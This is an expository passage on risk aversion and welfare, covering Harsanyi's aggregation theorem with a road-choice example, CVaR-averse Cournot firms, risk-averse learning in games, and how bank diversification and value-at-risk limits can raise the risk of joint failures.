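This argument is stronger than the table suggests, because it can also cover shared accidents, which delay everyone. If accidents on different days are independent, the yearly average on the risky road still varies little. Over 250 working days, the risky road averages about 25 minutes a day in the worst quarter of years and about 26 in the worst 1 per cent. The safe road always takes 30 minutes. So for ordinary commuting, a planner who cares about the tail of the yearly total should still choose the risky road.

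A second argument doesn't depend on repetition. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about a planner who ranks gambles on behalf of a group. It assumes that every member ranks gambles by expected utility, where utility measures how much an outcome matters to that person, and that the planner ranks them by the expected value of its own utility. It also assumes the Pareto principle: if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner, and if everyone prefers one, so does the planner. Under these assumptions, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but several later authors have supplied sound ones.

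The theorem tells the planner to add up the drivers' expected utilities, which need not be proportional to minutes of delay. Suppose the harm of a delay grows with the cube of its length, perhaps because long delays make people miss flights and operations. The expected harm is then 28,800 on the risky road and 27,000 on the safe road, so every driver and Harsanyi's planner prefer the safe road. The theorem does rule out a further penalty for days on which many people do badly together. The drivers' utilities already include their dislike of risk, so a planner who added more caution would count it twice.

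In a thought experiment, Harsanyi also argued that someone with an equal chance of being any member of society would want the highest average utility. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) observes that maximizing this average treats people equally beforehand but does not rule out extreme inequality afterwards.

### Persistent shocks and losses that nobody can make up

The long-run argument depends on having many independent occasions, which may come from different drivers or different days. A lasting shock that affects everyone removes both sources of independence. If a damaged bridge slows everyone for a whole year, the yearly average is either 20 or 60 minutes a day, and its CVaR is again 36 minutes. Repetition then helps only if the planner can wait for many such years.

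Repetition can even make things worse if a loss is permanent. Suppose a group can earn 4 a year safely, or 6 a year with a 2 per cent chance each year of losing that year's payoff and everything afterwards. Over 30 years the safe policy yields 120. The risky policy has an expected total of about 134, but the worst quarter of its outcomes averages only about 38, and the cumulative chance of ruin rises every year instead of averaging out.

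This defeats the appeal to the law of large numbers, but it doesn't show that expected welfare is the wrong measure, because the 134 already includes the lost years. A planner who looks further ahead may prefer the safe policy on expected value alone. Over 50 years the safe policy yields 200, and the risky one has an expected total of about 187.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, makes a similar point about catastrophes. He suspects that people want to avoid widespread disaster no matter what they must give up only because they fear that a disaster in one generation threatens the existence of the next. He proposes including future people in the population whose welfare the planner adds up. This seems right if the planner can estimate the later losses. Otherwise, a tail measure may be a rough but useful substitute.

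### Fairness between people

Diamond (1967) raises a different objection to Harsanyi's theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Suppose a planner can either give Ann a prize worth 4 and Bob nothing, or toss a coin to decide who gets the prize. Harsanyi's planner is indifferent, because the sum is 4 either way. Diamond considers the coin toss better because it gives both a fair chance. He keeps the Pareto principle but drops the assumption that the planner maximises an expected utility. His planner instead prefers people's expected utilities to be more equal.

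Fleurbaey objects that a planner who looks only at expected utilities can approve a change that is sure to do harm. He imagines a climate change that will benefit either the high latitudes or the low ones and hurt the other, making the distribution of well-being much worse than today's either way. If everyone's expected utility stays the same, the planner considers the change harmless, even though it is sure to make the world worse by the planner's own standards.

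Fleurbaey proposes to look at inequality after the event. For each outcome, the planner finds the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution, and then takes the expected value of this level. Such a planner prefers giving Ann and Bob 2 each to the coin toss for a prize of 4, though both are indifferent beforehand.

A planner who judges each day by the average delay of the worst-off quarter of drivers disagrees completely about the two roads with one who maximises tail welfare. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* applies CVaR across people in a similar way, and in an example using college attendance data, the measure directed more places to people with low welfare. With independent accidents, the worst-off quarter on the risky road averages 36 minutes every day, so the planner prefers the safe road. With a shared accident,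 everyone has the same delay, so there is no inequality, and the planner prefers the risky road because its average delay is 24 minutes, compared with 30 on the safe road.

Fleurbaey's approach therefore favours everyone having good or bad luck together, while tail welfare favours one person's good luck offsetting another's bad luck. Concern for the worst-off is a good reason to reject a simple sum, but not to maximise tail welfare.

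A drawback of Fleurbaey's approach is that the value of a gamble to one group can depend on how well off the unaffected people are, including people who are already dead. Requiring the planner to respect a group's preferences whenever its members share a risk equally and nobody else is affected would avoid this. But he proves that this requirement leads back to a weighted sum of expected utilities, provided that the planner never ranks an option lower when it is better in every outcome.

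Suppose Ann and Bob each have 2 for certain. Ann would rather take a coin flip that gives her 4.1 or 0.1, and Bob would be unaffected, so the planner must approve. Both would refuse a coin flip that gives them 2.9 each or 0.9 each, so the planner must reject it. The planner must then rank the first gamble above the second. But anyone who dislikes inequality enough prefers the second gamble however the coin lands, because they prefer 2.9 each to 4.1 for Ann and 2 for Bob, and 0.9 each to 0.1 for Ann and 2 for Bob.

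### Overriding what everyone prefers

Every planner in this debate will sometimes impose a road that no driver wants:

| | Independent accidents | One shared accident |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral drivers prefer | risky | risky |
| CVaR drivers prefer | safe | safe |
| Planner who counts the expected total | risky | risky |
| Planner who maximises tail welfare | risky | safe |
| Planner who looks at the worst-off quarter of drivers | safe | risky |

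If the drivers are risk-neutral, a planner who maximises tail welfare overrides all of them when accidents are shared. If the drivers use CVaR, the same planner overrides all of them when accidents are independent, despite using the same measure and the same α. Only a planner who adds up the drivers' individual CVaRs would always agree with CVaR drivers.

Fleurbaey argues that people's preferences before an event deserve less respect than the preferences they would have if they knew the outcome. With independent accidents, the planner knows that about 100 of the 1,000 drivers will lose 40 minutes, though not which ones. Those 100 would choose the safe road if they knew, and the planner can give their informed preference priority over everyone's uninformed one. This reasoning does not support overriding risk-neutral drivers who face a shared accident, because the planner then knows no more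 than they do. In that case, Fleurbaey holds that the planner should follow the drivers' unanimous preference.

*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) argues that people who act on behalf of society ought to be more careful than they are with their own affairs. It therefore calls Harsanyi's Pareto principle too permissive, because the principle requires a planner who judges a gamble with one person's money to be exactly as risk-averse as that person. This argument is persuasive when an official has to guess what people want, but much less so when everyone affected has said they would rather take the risk.

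A planner can have better reasons to impose the safe road when accidents are shared. One is that the drivers may misjudge the chance of an accident. The CVaR of 36 minutes is also the mean delay if that chance is 40 per cent instead of 10, so a planner who thinks this possible may distrust a preference that depends on the lower figure. Another is that a blocked road also delays ambulances, and the patients waiting for them had no say in the drivers' choice.

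## Competing firms: cautious producers gain and consumers lose

Firms that fear weak demand produce less, which raises the price. The firms can gain from this both on average and in the worst outcomes, while their customers lose. A planner must therefore decide whose payoffs to add up before deciding how to weigh good outcomes against bad ones, which was the question in the traffic debate.

In Cournot competition, a standard model of a market with few sellers, each firm chooses how much to produce, and total output determines the price. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is a − Q, where a is the strength of demand and Q is the firms' total output. The firms choose their outputs before they know a, which is 9 with probability 0.25 and 13 otherwise.

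If a firm produces q and its rival produces r, the firm earns q(a − q − r). A risk-neutral firm uses the average value of a, which is 12, so its best output is (12 − r)/2. Two such firms produce 4 each. A firm that maximises CVaR at α = 0.25 uses only the weak-demand value of a, which is 9, so its best output is (9 − r)/2, and two such firms produce 3 each.

| | Risk-neutral firms | CVaR firms |
|---|---|---|
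| Price when demand is weak | 1 | 3 |
| Price when demand is strong | 5 | 7 |
| Joint profit, mean | 32 | 36 |
| Joint profit, worst quarter | 8 | 18 |
| Consumer surplus | 32 | 18 |
| Total surplus, mean | 64 | 54 |
| Total surplus, worst quarter | 40 | 36 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay. In this market it equals Q²/2 whether demand is weak or strong, so consumers bear no risk and their loss of 14 is certain. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus profit.

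### Caution as a substitute for a cartel

The firms gain because each normally ignores that an extra unit of its output lowers the price of everything its rival sells. Two risk-neutral firms therefore produce 8 units in total, while a monopolist maximising expected profit would produce only 6. The cautious firms also produce 6 in total because they fear weak demand, so together they earn the same average profit as a perfect cartel, without any agreement.

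Caution worked in a similar way on the road, where it had the same effect as a toll. But overuse of the road hurt the drivers themselves, whereas the firms' "overproduction" benefits consumers by more than it costs the firms.

Too much caution can still lower the average profit. Suppose the firms have a constant cost per unit, and let a be demand minus that cost. If the weak value of a were 5 instead of 9 and the mean were still 12, the cautious firms would each produce 5/3 units. Their expected joint profit would be about 28.9, less than the 32 of risk-neutral firms, though their joint profit in the worst quarter of cases would rise from −24 to about 5.6. In this model, caution at α = 0.25 raises the average joint profit only if the weak value of a is more than half the mean.

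### Whose payoffs count

The Cournot model represents consumers only by a demand curve, not as players. In the example, caution raises both expected welfare and tail welfare if the joint payoff is the sum of the players' payoffs, but lowers both if the joint payoff also includes consumers. Total surplus falls from 72 to 60 when demand is strong and from 40 to 36 when it is weak, so the second result holds for every α.

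A competition authority has good reason to include consumers in its measure of welfare. Leaving them out is easier to defend when the planner isn't responsible for them, as when two national producers export everything they make. The same choice about whom to count arises for any group of agents whose actions affect outsiders, because a measure that covers only the group can rise when the group shifts losses onto others.

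### The cost of being the only cautious firm

Both firms gain when both are cautious, but neither gains from its own caution:

| Firm's attitude | Rival's attitude | Firm's output | Expected profit | CVaR of profit, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Risk-neutral | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| CVaR | Risk-neutral | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Risk-neutral | CVaR | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| CVaR | CVaR | 3 | 18 | 9 |

If only one firm becomes cautious, it cuts its output from 4 to 2, and its rival expands from 4 to 5. The cautious firm's average profit falls by 6, while its CVaR stays at 4 because the rival's expansion cancels the benefit of caution. If the rival is already cautious, the firm's CVaR is higher when the firm is risk-neutral. An owner who cares only about CVaR therefore does at least as well with a manager who ignores risk, provided that the rival knows this and responds.

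The firms in this example can respond to risk only by changing their output. Electricity producers can also trade risk with their customers, which changes the result.

### Learning from a firm's own costs

Real firms rarely know the demand curve or their rivals' plans. Wang, Shen and Zavlanos (2022), in *Risk-Averse No-Regret Learning in Online Convex Games*, studied whether agents can learn to minimise the CVaR of their costs when they see nothing but the costs they have incurred. They believed their work to be the first on risk-averse learning in games of this type, in which each agent's cost is a convex function of its own action. For firms in a Cournot market, their method repeats four steps:

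1. Each firm shifts its planned output slightly up or down at random.
2. All the firms hold their outputs fixed for several rounds of trading, and each records its own costs.
3. Each firm averages the worst share α of these costs to estimate its CVaR.
4. It moves its planned output in proportion to this estimate, in the direction opposite to the random shift if the estimate is positive.

In the last step, a firm with a positive estimate always moves away from the shift it has just tried, but it moves further after a high-cost shift than after a low-cost one. Over many steps, these moves add up to a change that lowers its CVaR.

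Wang and colleagues prove a bound on each firm's regret. Regret is the sum of the CVaRs the firm incurred at each step, minus the sum it would have incurred with the best single output in hindsight, given what its rivals did. With high probability, regret after T steps grows no faster than about T^(1 − a/4), where a is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how many rounds the firms use for each step. Average regret per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Even with a close to 1, halving the bound on average regret takes about 16 times as many steps. Longer runs also use more rounds per step, so this requires about 256 times as many trading rounds.

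More cautious agents learn more slowly. The bound on the error in an estimated CVaR is proportional to 1/α and inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. An agent with α = 0.05 therefore needs 400 times as many observations as a risk-neutral agent to get the same bound.

The method also uses fewer rounds per step as training goes on, until there is only one. With a single observation, the "worst share" is just the observation itself, which on average equals the mean cost and reveals nothing about the tail. The agents' updates are therefore nearly risk-neutral near the end of a run. In the experiment, the number of observations per step fell to three or fewer after 15,000 steps, and Wang and colleagues responded by reusing observations from the previous step. A second variant subtracts the previous CVaR estimate from the current one, which makes the updates much less erratic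 without changing their average direction. Both variants reached the same CVaRs as the original method in fewer steps. Later that year, *A Zeroth-Order Momentum Method for Risk-Averse Online Convex Games* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) extended the reuse to the full history of costs and reported better results than earlier methods in a Cournot game.

A group can have low regret without doing well. In the first example, two risk-neutral firms that produce 4 each have no regret, because each is doing its best against the other, yet both would earn more if both produced 3. Regret is also a sum over steps, with a separate CVaR for each one. If the shocks are independent, a firm that cares about its yearly profit has little reason to guard against each day's bad luck, as with commuters who care about their yearly travel time.

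The test market had two firms, a price of 2 − Q, and a cost per unit of 0.1 plus a random amount between 0 and 1. One firm had α = 0.5 and the other α = 0.3. Wang and colleagues compared their algorithms by the CVaR each firm reached and did not report joint profit or consumer surplus, but both follow from the market's equilibrium. Risk-neutral firms would produce 0.47 each, while these two produce about 0.42 and 0.32. Compared with risk-neutral firms, their expected joint profit, before a fixed cost that caution doesn't affect, is about 12 per cent higher, and expected total surplus is about 13 per cent lower. This is the same pattern as in the first example, but here the risk comes from costs instead of demand.

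### From low regret to equilibrium

Agents with low regret can cycle forever without reaching an equilibrium. In the 2022 experiments, Wang and colleagues checked for an equilibrium only with risk-neutral firms, whose outputs did approach it. In *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) then proved convergence for better-informed CVaR agents, where each firm knows its own cost function and sees its rivals' past outputs.

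The extra knowledge lets a firm reuse every shock it has seen. At each step, the firm calculates what each past shock would have cost it at the current outputs, takes the worst share α of those cases, and averages how its cost in them would change with its own output. That average estimates the slope of its CVaR. The sample grows at every step, whereas in the earlier method it shrinks. With high probability, the average squared distance from the equilibrium falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

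In the Cournot test, one firm had α = 0.4 and the other α = 0.8, with a cost per unit of 0.2 plus a random amount between 0 and 1. The equilibrium outputs are 0.267 and 0.467. Two risk-neutral firms would produce 0.433 each, so the less cautious firm produces more than it would if both were risk-neutral, even though it is risk-averse. The new method approached the equilibrium faster than the momentum method, as expected, because its agents have more information.

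*Asymmetric Feedback Learning in Online Convex Games* (2023) pairs a risk-averse firm, which minimizes the CVaR of its costs and sees only those costs, with a risk-neutral firm that knows how its expected cost changes with its output. The two firms converged faster than when both had to learn from costs alone.

The 2024 proof requires that the random part of a firm's cost depend only on its own output. This condition holds when the level of demand is uncertain, but not when it is uncertain how steeply the price falls with total output, because then a rival's extra output makes the firm's own profit riskier.

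In an example from Wang and colleagues where the condition fails, two identical agents have costs that include a random multiple of the product of their actions. If the agents are risk-neutral, the game has a single equilibrium. At α = 0.5, it has infinitely many, because any pair of actions that adds up to a certain total is an equilibrium. If α is even smaller and actions can't be negative, the game has equilibria in which only one agent is active. Caution about a risk that grows with the rival's activity can therefore push one of the agents out.

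### When cautious players have no equilibrium

Some games have no equilibrium unless players randomise, and players who dislike all randomness may refuse to. Suppose a firm launches product A or product B while an imitator prepares to copy one of them. The imitator gets 1 if it guesses correctly and 0 otherwise. The firm's payoffs are:

| | Imitator copies A | Imitator copies B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm launches A | 0 | 4 |
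| Firm launches B | 3 | 1 |

With risk-neutral players, both toss a fair coin in equilibrium and the firm earns 2 on average. Suppose instead that the firm maximises CVaR at α = 0.5 and counts its own coin toss as part of the risk. If the imitator copies B with probability 5/8, launching A and launching B each have a CVaR of 1, but choosing between them with a fair coin has a CVaR of 0.625. At any other probability, the firm strictly prefers one of the products. The firm therefore never randomises. No equilibrium exists, because the imitator copies whichever product the firm launches and the firm then prefers to switch.

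This happens because CVaR is a maximum over η, and for any fixed η the expression being maximized is linear in the probabilities with which a player mixes its actions. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so mixing two equally good actions is never better than playing either one alone, and it is usually worse.

Gangwani and Sinha (2026), in *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures*, avoid this problem by applying the risk measure only to outside uncertainty, which they represent by a finite sample of possible payoff tables. Players take the ordinary expected value over everyone's random choices of action. An equilibrium in mixed strategies then always exists.

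Under this rule, a coin toss can look safer than it is. In one of the paper's examples, two players each choose between two actions. With probability 0.6, both get 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. With probability 0.4, both get 1 if their actions differ and 0 otherwise. If they always match, they get 1 with probability 0.6. If one player chooses by tossing a fair coin, the average payoff over the toss is 0.5 in either case, so 0.5 counts as a riskless payoff in the model. Sufficiently cautious players prefer it, and the equilibria with matching actions disappear. But the players still receive either 1 or 0, and they receive 1 only half the time, so neither expected welfare nor tail welfare improves. The coin toss protects them only against the possibility that the 0.6 is wrong.

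### A cautious player whose opponent adapts

A second example from Gangwani and Sinha has one player with an uncertain payoff, who maximises (1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR. They present the falling variance of this player's payoff as an advantage of caution. But their formulas also imply that the player's payoff gets worse in the bad state. For α below one half, after averaging over both players' random choices, its payoffs are:

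| Weight on CVaR, w | Mean payoff | Payoff in the bad state | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.028 |

In a mixed equilibrium, the opponent's probabilities must leave the player indifferent between its actions. As the player grows more averse to its risky action, the safe one must become less attractive to keep the player indifferent. The opponent therefore plays less often the move that gives the player a higher average payoff, whichever action the player takes. The opponent's expected payoff stays at 1.5, so the joint payoff falls with the player's, both on average and in the bad state.

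In a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, caution supports cooperation instead of undermining it as in the stag hunt, because defecting is now the riskier choice. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 2.5 on average and cooperating yields 2.25. But defecting yields 5 half the time and nothing otherwise, while cooperating yields 3 three-quarters of the time. A player who subtracts a large enough multiple of the average shortfall below the mean from the expected payoff therefore prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but mutual cooperation becomes one too. Moving from the first to the second raises expected welfare from 1.5 to 4.5 and tail welfare at α = 0.5 from 1 to 3.

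Gangwani and Sinha tested this game with players who knew only five random draws of the payoff table. Over 100 repetitions, more cautious players generally had higher average payoffs on fresh data, though not every increase in caution raised the average, and their worst-case payoff was lower.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the mean can exceed the CVaR by at most 1 − α. A player who maximises the weighted objective therefore gives up at most w(1 − α) in expected payoff, compared with the most it could get by changing only its own strategy. This bound is weak at w = 1 and α = 0.25, where it equals 0.75. It also takes the other players' behaviour as given, so it doesn't cover losses that arise because opponents adapt to a player's caution.

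### How hard these equilibria are to compute

Gangwani and Sinha prove that approximating an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for CVaR and two similar measures. Approximating an ordinary Nash equilibrium is equally hard, so risk aversion does not make the problem harder here.

An ordinary two-player game with rational payoffs always has a Nash equilibrium with rational probabilities. When players use risk measures, some two-player games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which a computer cannot write out in full. The quantal response equilibria of the shared-effort games are easier to compute than these exact equilibria.

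In the tests, methods that solved the equilibrium equations directly failed as the games grew. Gradient methods did better, but they came within 0.01 of an equilibrium in fewer than half the cases when games had 50 actions per player and 500 to 4,000 payoff tables sampled from varied distributions.

### Learning when players differ in their attitudes to risk

When players differ in how much they dislike risk, a common way of scoring learning algorithms can hide poor results for most players. Fei and Xu (2024) show this in *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for Markov games in which each agent maximises an entropic risk measure with its own parameter β. An agent is risk-averse if β is negative and risk-seeking if β is positive, and |β| measures how sensitive it is to risk.

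The usual score finds, in each episode, the agent that could gain most by changing its policy alone, and adds up these gains. In the hardest games, every algorithm must accumulate a regret proportional to

Φ(β) = (exp(|β|H) − 1) / (|β|H)

where H is the number of steps in an episode and β belongs to the most sensitive agent. This factor grows exponentially because rare outcomes dominate a sensitive agent's objective, and it takes many episodes to learn how rare they are. With H = 10, Φ is about 2,200 for |β| = 1 but only 1.7 for |β| = 0.1.

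An algorithm can therefore appear nearly optimal as long as no agent's regret exceeds the level that is unavoidable for the most sensitive agent. Fei and Xu give an example in which agents don't affect one another and each chooses between a good action and a worthless one. An algorithm that always assigns the good action to the most sensitive agent and the worthless one to all the others still matches the theoretical limit. With the numbers above, an agent with |β| = 0.1 learning alone would have a regret bound nearly 1,300 times smaller.

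Fei and Xu's remedy, risk-balanced regret, divides each agent's possible gain by its own Φ(β) before taking the largest. Keeping this regret low requires every agent to learn well relative to how hard its objective is to learn. They also give an algorithm whose risk-balanced regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The bound also depends on the number of joint actions, which rises exponentially with the number of agents.

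The work is theoretical and shows only that the usual score would not reveal neglect of the less sensitive agents, not that algorithms in use neglect them. The problem also fades in very long runs, since any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero must eventually serve every agent. Risk-balanced regret also doesn't equalize payoffs. In the Cournot test with α = 0.4 and 0.8, perfect learning still leaves the more cautious firm with an expected profit of 0.15 before fixed costs and its rival with 0.26, whereas two risk-neutral firms would earn 0.19 each.

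## Banks: lower individual risk and more joint failures

In the traffic examples, something outside the drivers' control determined whether their losses coincided, but banks can make their own losses coincide. If each bank spreads its money more widely to reduce its own risk, the banks end up holding the same assets and failing at the same time.

Suppose two independent assets each lose 0, 2 or 4 with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Two banks have the same amount to invest, and a bank fails if it loses 2 or more. The banks could each hold a different asset, or both could split their money equally between the two. They could also lean towards different assets, with one bank putting 75% in the first and 25% in the second, and the other doing the reverse.

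| | One asset each | 75–25 and 25–75 | Both 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given bank fails | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Probability that both fail | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Each bank's average loss in its worst fifth of cases | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Combined average loss in the worst fifth of cases | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

When the banks switch from holding one asset each to splitting their holdings equally between both, each bank's average loss in its worst fifth of cases falls by about a third, but the probability that both fail triples. Their portfolios are then identical, so a loss of 4 on either asset makes both banks fail, even if the other asset loses nothing.

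A bank's losses here depend only on its own portfolio. A bank that maximises CVaR at α = 0.2 therefore splits its money equally whatever the other bank does, and the only equilibrium between two such banks is the arrangement with the most joint failures. Risk-neutral banks would be indifferent among the three arrangements, because the average loss per bank is always 0.5. A bank that cared only about its probability of failure would prefer 75–25, because it could then survive the collapse of its smaller holding.

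### What the combined loss leaves out

The two banks together own the same two assets in every column, so their combined loss always has the same distribution. Expected welfare and tail welfare, if computed from the banks' payoffs alone, are therefore the same in all three arrangements for any tail share. The sum of the banks' individual CVaRs even improves, from −5.0 to −3.4, when they move from one asset each to an equal split.

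Adding up the payoffs hides the harm because one bank's good result offsets the other's bad one. If one asset loses 4 and the other loses nothing, the combined loss is 4 however the banks divide the assets. But one bank survives if each holds a different asset, while both fail if each holds half of each asset.

That difference matters if banks failing together does more harm than the same failures happening separately. *Efficient Asset Allocations* describes one source of this extra harm. A failing bank has to sell its assets, which pushes down their prices and hurts other troubled banks that have to sell at the same time. Borrowers may also suffer more if they have no healthy bank to turn to.

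Suppose a joint failure costs 10 on top of the banks' own losses. The equal split is now worse on both measures. Its expected combined loss is 2.2, compared with 1.4 when each bank holds one asset, and its average loss over the worst fifth of cases is 9.4, compared with 5.4.

An equal split produces 0.24 failures on average, compared with 0.40 when each bank holds one asset. But if only the costs of failure matter, the equal split is worse than one asset each once a joint failure costs more than four times as much as a single one. The 75–25 arrangement is better than either.

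Counting this cost is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem rules out an extra penalty merely because many people do badly together, but this cost consists of actual losses to depositors, borrowers and other banks. A planner who omits these losses is like one who judges a market by firms' profits and ignores consumers.

### How much sharing is too much

Wagner (2010) showed in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* that the problem also arises when losses vary continuously. In the model, two banks each start with their own asset, and the assets' returns are independent and spread evenly between 0 and s. A bank fails if its portfolio returns less than d, the amount it owes its depositors.

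If each bank moves a share r of its money into the other's asset, where r is at most one half, the probability that both fail is

(d/s)² / (1 − r)

The probability that both banks fail rises with r from the start. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, derive this by plotting the two returns along the sides of a square. Without sharing, both banks fail only in a small square in the corner, where both returns are below d. Sharing adds a triangle on each side of this small square. In each triangle, one asset's return is very low and the other's is slightly above d, so a bank that would have survived on its own asset now fails as well.

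The probability that a given bank fails is (d/s)² / (2r(1 − r)) when r lies between d/s and one half. For d/s = 0.2, the results are:

| Share in the other bank's asset | A given bank fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.107 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

As r approaches one half, further sharing hardly reduces a bank's own probability of failure, because r(1 − r) is almost flat there. But the probability of joint failure keeps rising, so full diversification is no longer best once a joint failure costs more than two single failures. If a joint failure costs eight times as much as a single one, the best share is about 27 per cent. Wagner concludes that the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low.

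According to Cadenas and colleagues, Wagner argues that banks with more diversified portfolios should face higher capital charges, meaning they should fund more of their assets with their owners' money. Cadenas and colleagues object that measuring risk by value at risk leads to the opposite conclusion. The value at risk of the banks' combined position doesn't change when both banks share equally, and it is no higher than the sum of the two banks' individual figures. They therefore see no reason to discourage diversification if banks and regulators use this measure. They also warn that higher capital requirements may reduce banks' liquidity and profits.

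The calculation is right, but only for a single merged bank. With d/s = 0.2, the combined return falls below 2d with probability 0.08, whether or not the banks share. If they don't share, both fail with probability only 0.04. In the other cases one bank stays solvent, and its surplus doesn't cover the other's shortfall unless the two have merged or agreed to insure each other. Replacing value at risk with CVaR would not help, since sharing doesn't change the distribution of the combined return.

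A better objection to the capital charge is that diversification and similarity are different things. With only two assets, two banks can't both diversify fully without becoming identical. With four assets of the kind in the first example, they can diversify in different ways:

| Arrangement of two banks | A given bank fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Two assets each, none in common | 0.12 | 0.014 |
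| All four assets, split equally | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Individual and joint failures are both rarer when banks hold different pairs of assets, or split everything four ways, than when they hold one asset each, so a charge on diversification as such would discourage an improvement. Compared with different pairs, the four-way split nearly doubles joint failures but cuts individual failures by more than three-quarters. Different pairs would be the better choice only if a joint failure were at least about 18 times as harmful as a single one. The danger is therefore greatest when there are few independent assets to choose from.

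In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied systems with more banks and assets. They let the cost to society grow as a power of the number of banks that fail together. When this cost rises steeply, a regulator should want banks to diversify in different ways. In the first example with two assets, an equal split is worse than one asset each when the power is above 2.

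### Selling together under the same limit

Banks can fail together because they hold similar portfolios. Even a small loss can also spread between them if many follow the same rule for cutting risk.

Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and capital of 10, and a limit on its value at risk requires its capital to cover a 10 per cent fall in its assets. Bad news then lowers asset prices by 2 per cent. The bank's assets are now worth 98 and its capital is 8, which is enough for assets of only 80, so it has to sell 18. If every 20 units of sales lower the price by another 1 per cent, the bank loses more capital and has to sell again. Each round is smaller than the last, and the sales eventually stop. With several identical banks, the outcome is much worse:

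| Banks subject to the limit | Total fall in price | Capital left in each bank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 8.0 |
| One | 3.3% | 6.9 |
| Two | 6.4% | 4.9 |
| Three | 11.5% | 2.5 |

Every row assumes equally bad news. Each bank's sales keep it within its own limit but push the other banks over theirs. A limit on CVaR would have the same effect, because CVaR also grows in proportion to the size of a bank's holdings.

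In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) define "endogenous risk" as the part of market risk that the financial system adds to the risk from the original news. In their model, financial institutions trade with value investors, who buy more when prices fall. The institutions want only to maximise profit, but their value at risk must not exceed their capital. This constraint makes them behave as if they were risk-averse, and increasingly so as they lose capital. A sudden rise in "risk aversion" reported in the news may therefore come from tighter limits on traders rather than a change in their preferences.

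The effect on volatility depends on how much capital the institutions have. When they have plenty, they absorb shocks, and prices fluctuate less than they would from news alone. When capital is scarce, they sell into falling markets, and prices fluctuate much more. If they lose all their capital, volatility returns to its original level because no institutions are left to trade.

Assets with unrelated prospects can also start to move together, because institutions that lose money on one have to sell the others. Diversifying across them then protects a bank much less when it most needs protection.

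Danielsson and colleagues conclude that the institutions' trading lowers volatility in ordinary times but makes extreme events larger. Someone who judges the system by its long calm periods would therefore approve of trading that worsens the tail. Calm periods also lower measured risk, which allows banks to buy more risky assets before the next shock.

### Limits that ignore the worst losses

Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, identify a different problem with the same kind of limit. They consider an investor who maximises expected utility but must keep the probability of ending below some level of wealth to at most α. The investor insures against moderate losses but not against the worst outcomes, which have a total probability of α, because insuring against those costs the most.

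For example, suppose an investor will end with 110, 85 or 60, with probabilities of 0.76, 0.20 and 0.04, and must keep the probability of ending below 90 to at most 5 per cent. Raising the 85 to 90 satisfies the limit. At a fair price, this costs 1.25 in each of the other two outcomes. The average stays at 103, but the worst outcome falls from 60 to 58.75.

In Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, investors under a value-at-risk limit lose 1 to 10 per cent more in the worst outcomes than investors with no limit. In many of the realistic cases, they lose two to ten times as much as investors under a limit on expected losses below the floor, weighted by the cost of insuring against them. A limit on expected losses gives investors a reason to insure at least partly against the worst outcomes, as CVaR would.

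Basak and Shapiro also find that when many investors use value-at-risk limits, markets become more volatile as they fall and less volatile as they rise. In their model, the cause is extra buying rather than forced selling. An investor close to the boundary between its insured and uninsured outcomes buys more shares in the hope of finishing above the floor.

### What happened in 1998 and 2007–09

This makes evidence from real crises hard to interpret. Basak and Shapiro point to August 1998, when stock markets fell sharply, volatility was high, and some banks and hedge funds lost large amounts. Many of these institutions appear to have used value at risk, so the model could explain what happened. However, the model has been matched only to the general course of events. Testing it would require knowing whether the institutions bought or sold risky assets as prices fell.

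Danielsson and colleagues cite Adrian and Shin's finding that major financial intermediaries were rapidly reducing their debt relative to their capital during the financial crisis of 2007–09. This is more consistent with forced selling than with a gamble on recovery. But it doesn't show that value-at-risk limits caused the sales, because lenders who demand more collateral can also force a borrower to sell. Danielsson and colleagues include such lenders in their account of how a crisis spreads.

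Researchers can isolate the limits' effect by simulating the same market with and without them. In Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, the limits made prices lower on average and more volatile. *Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability* (2017) simulated individual traders and found cycles in which enough traders reached their limits to set off further sales. These cycles were more common when traders estimated volatility from a short period or set their limits at a less extreme threshold, which suggests that the effect depends on how a limit is designed.

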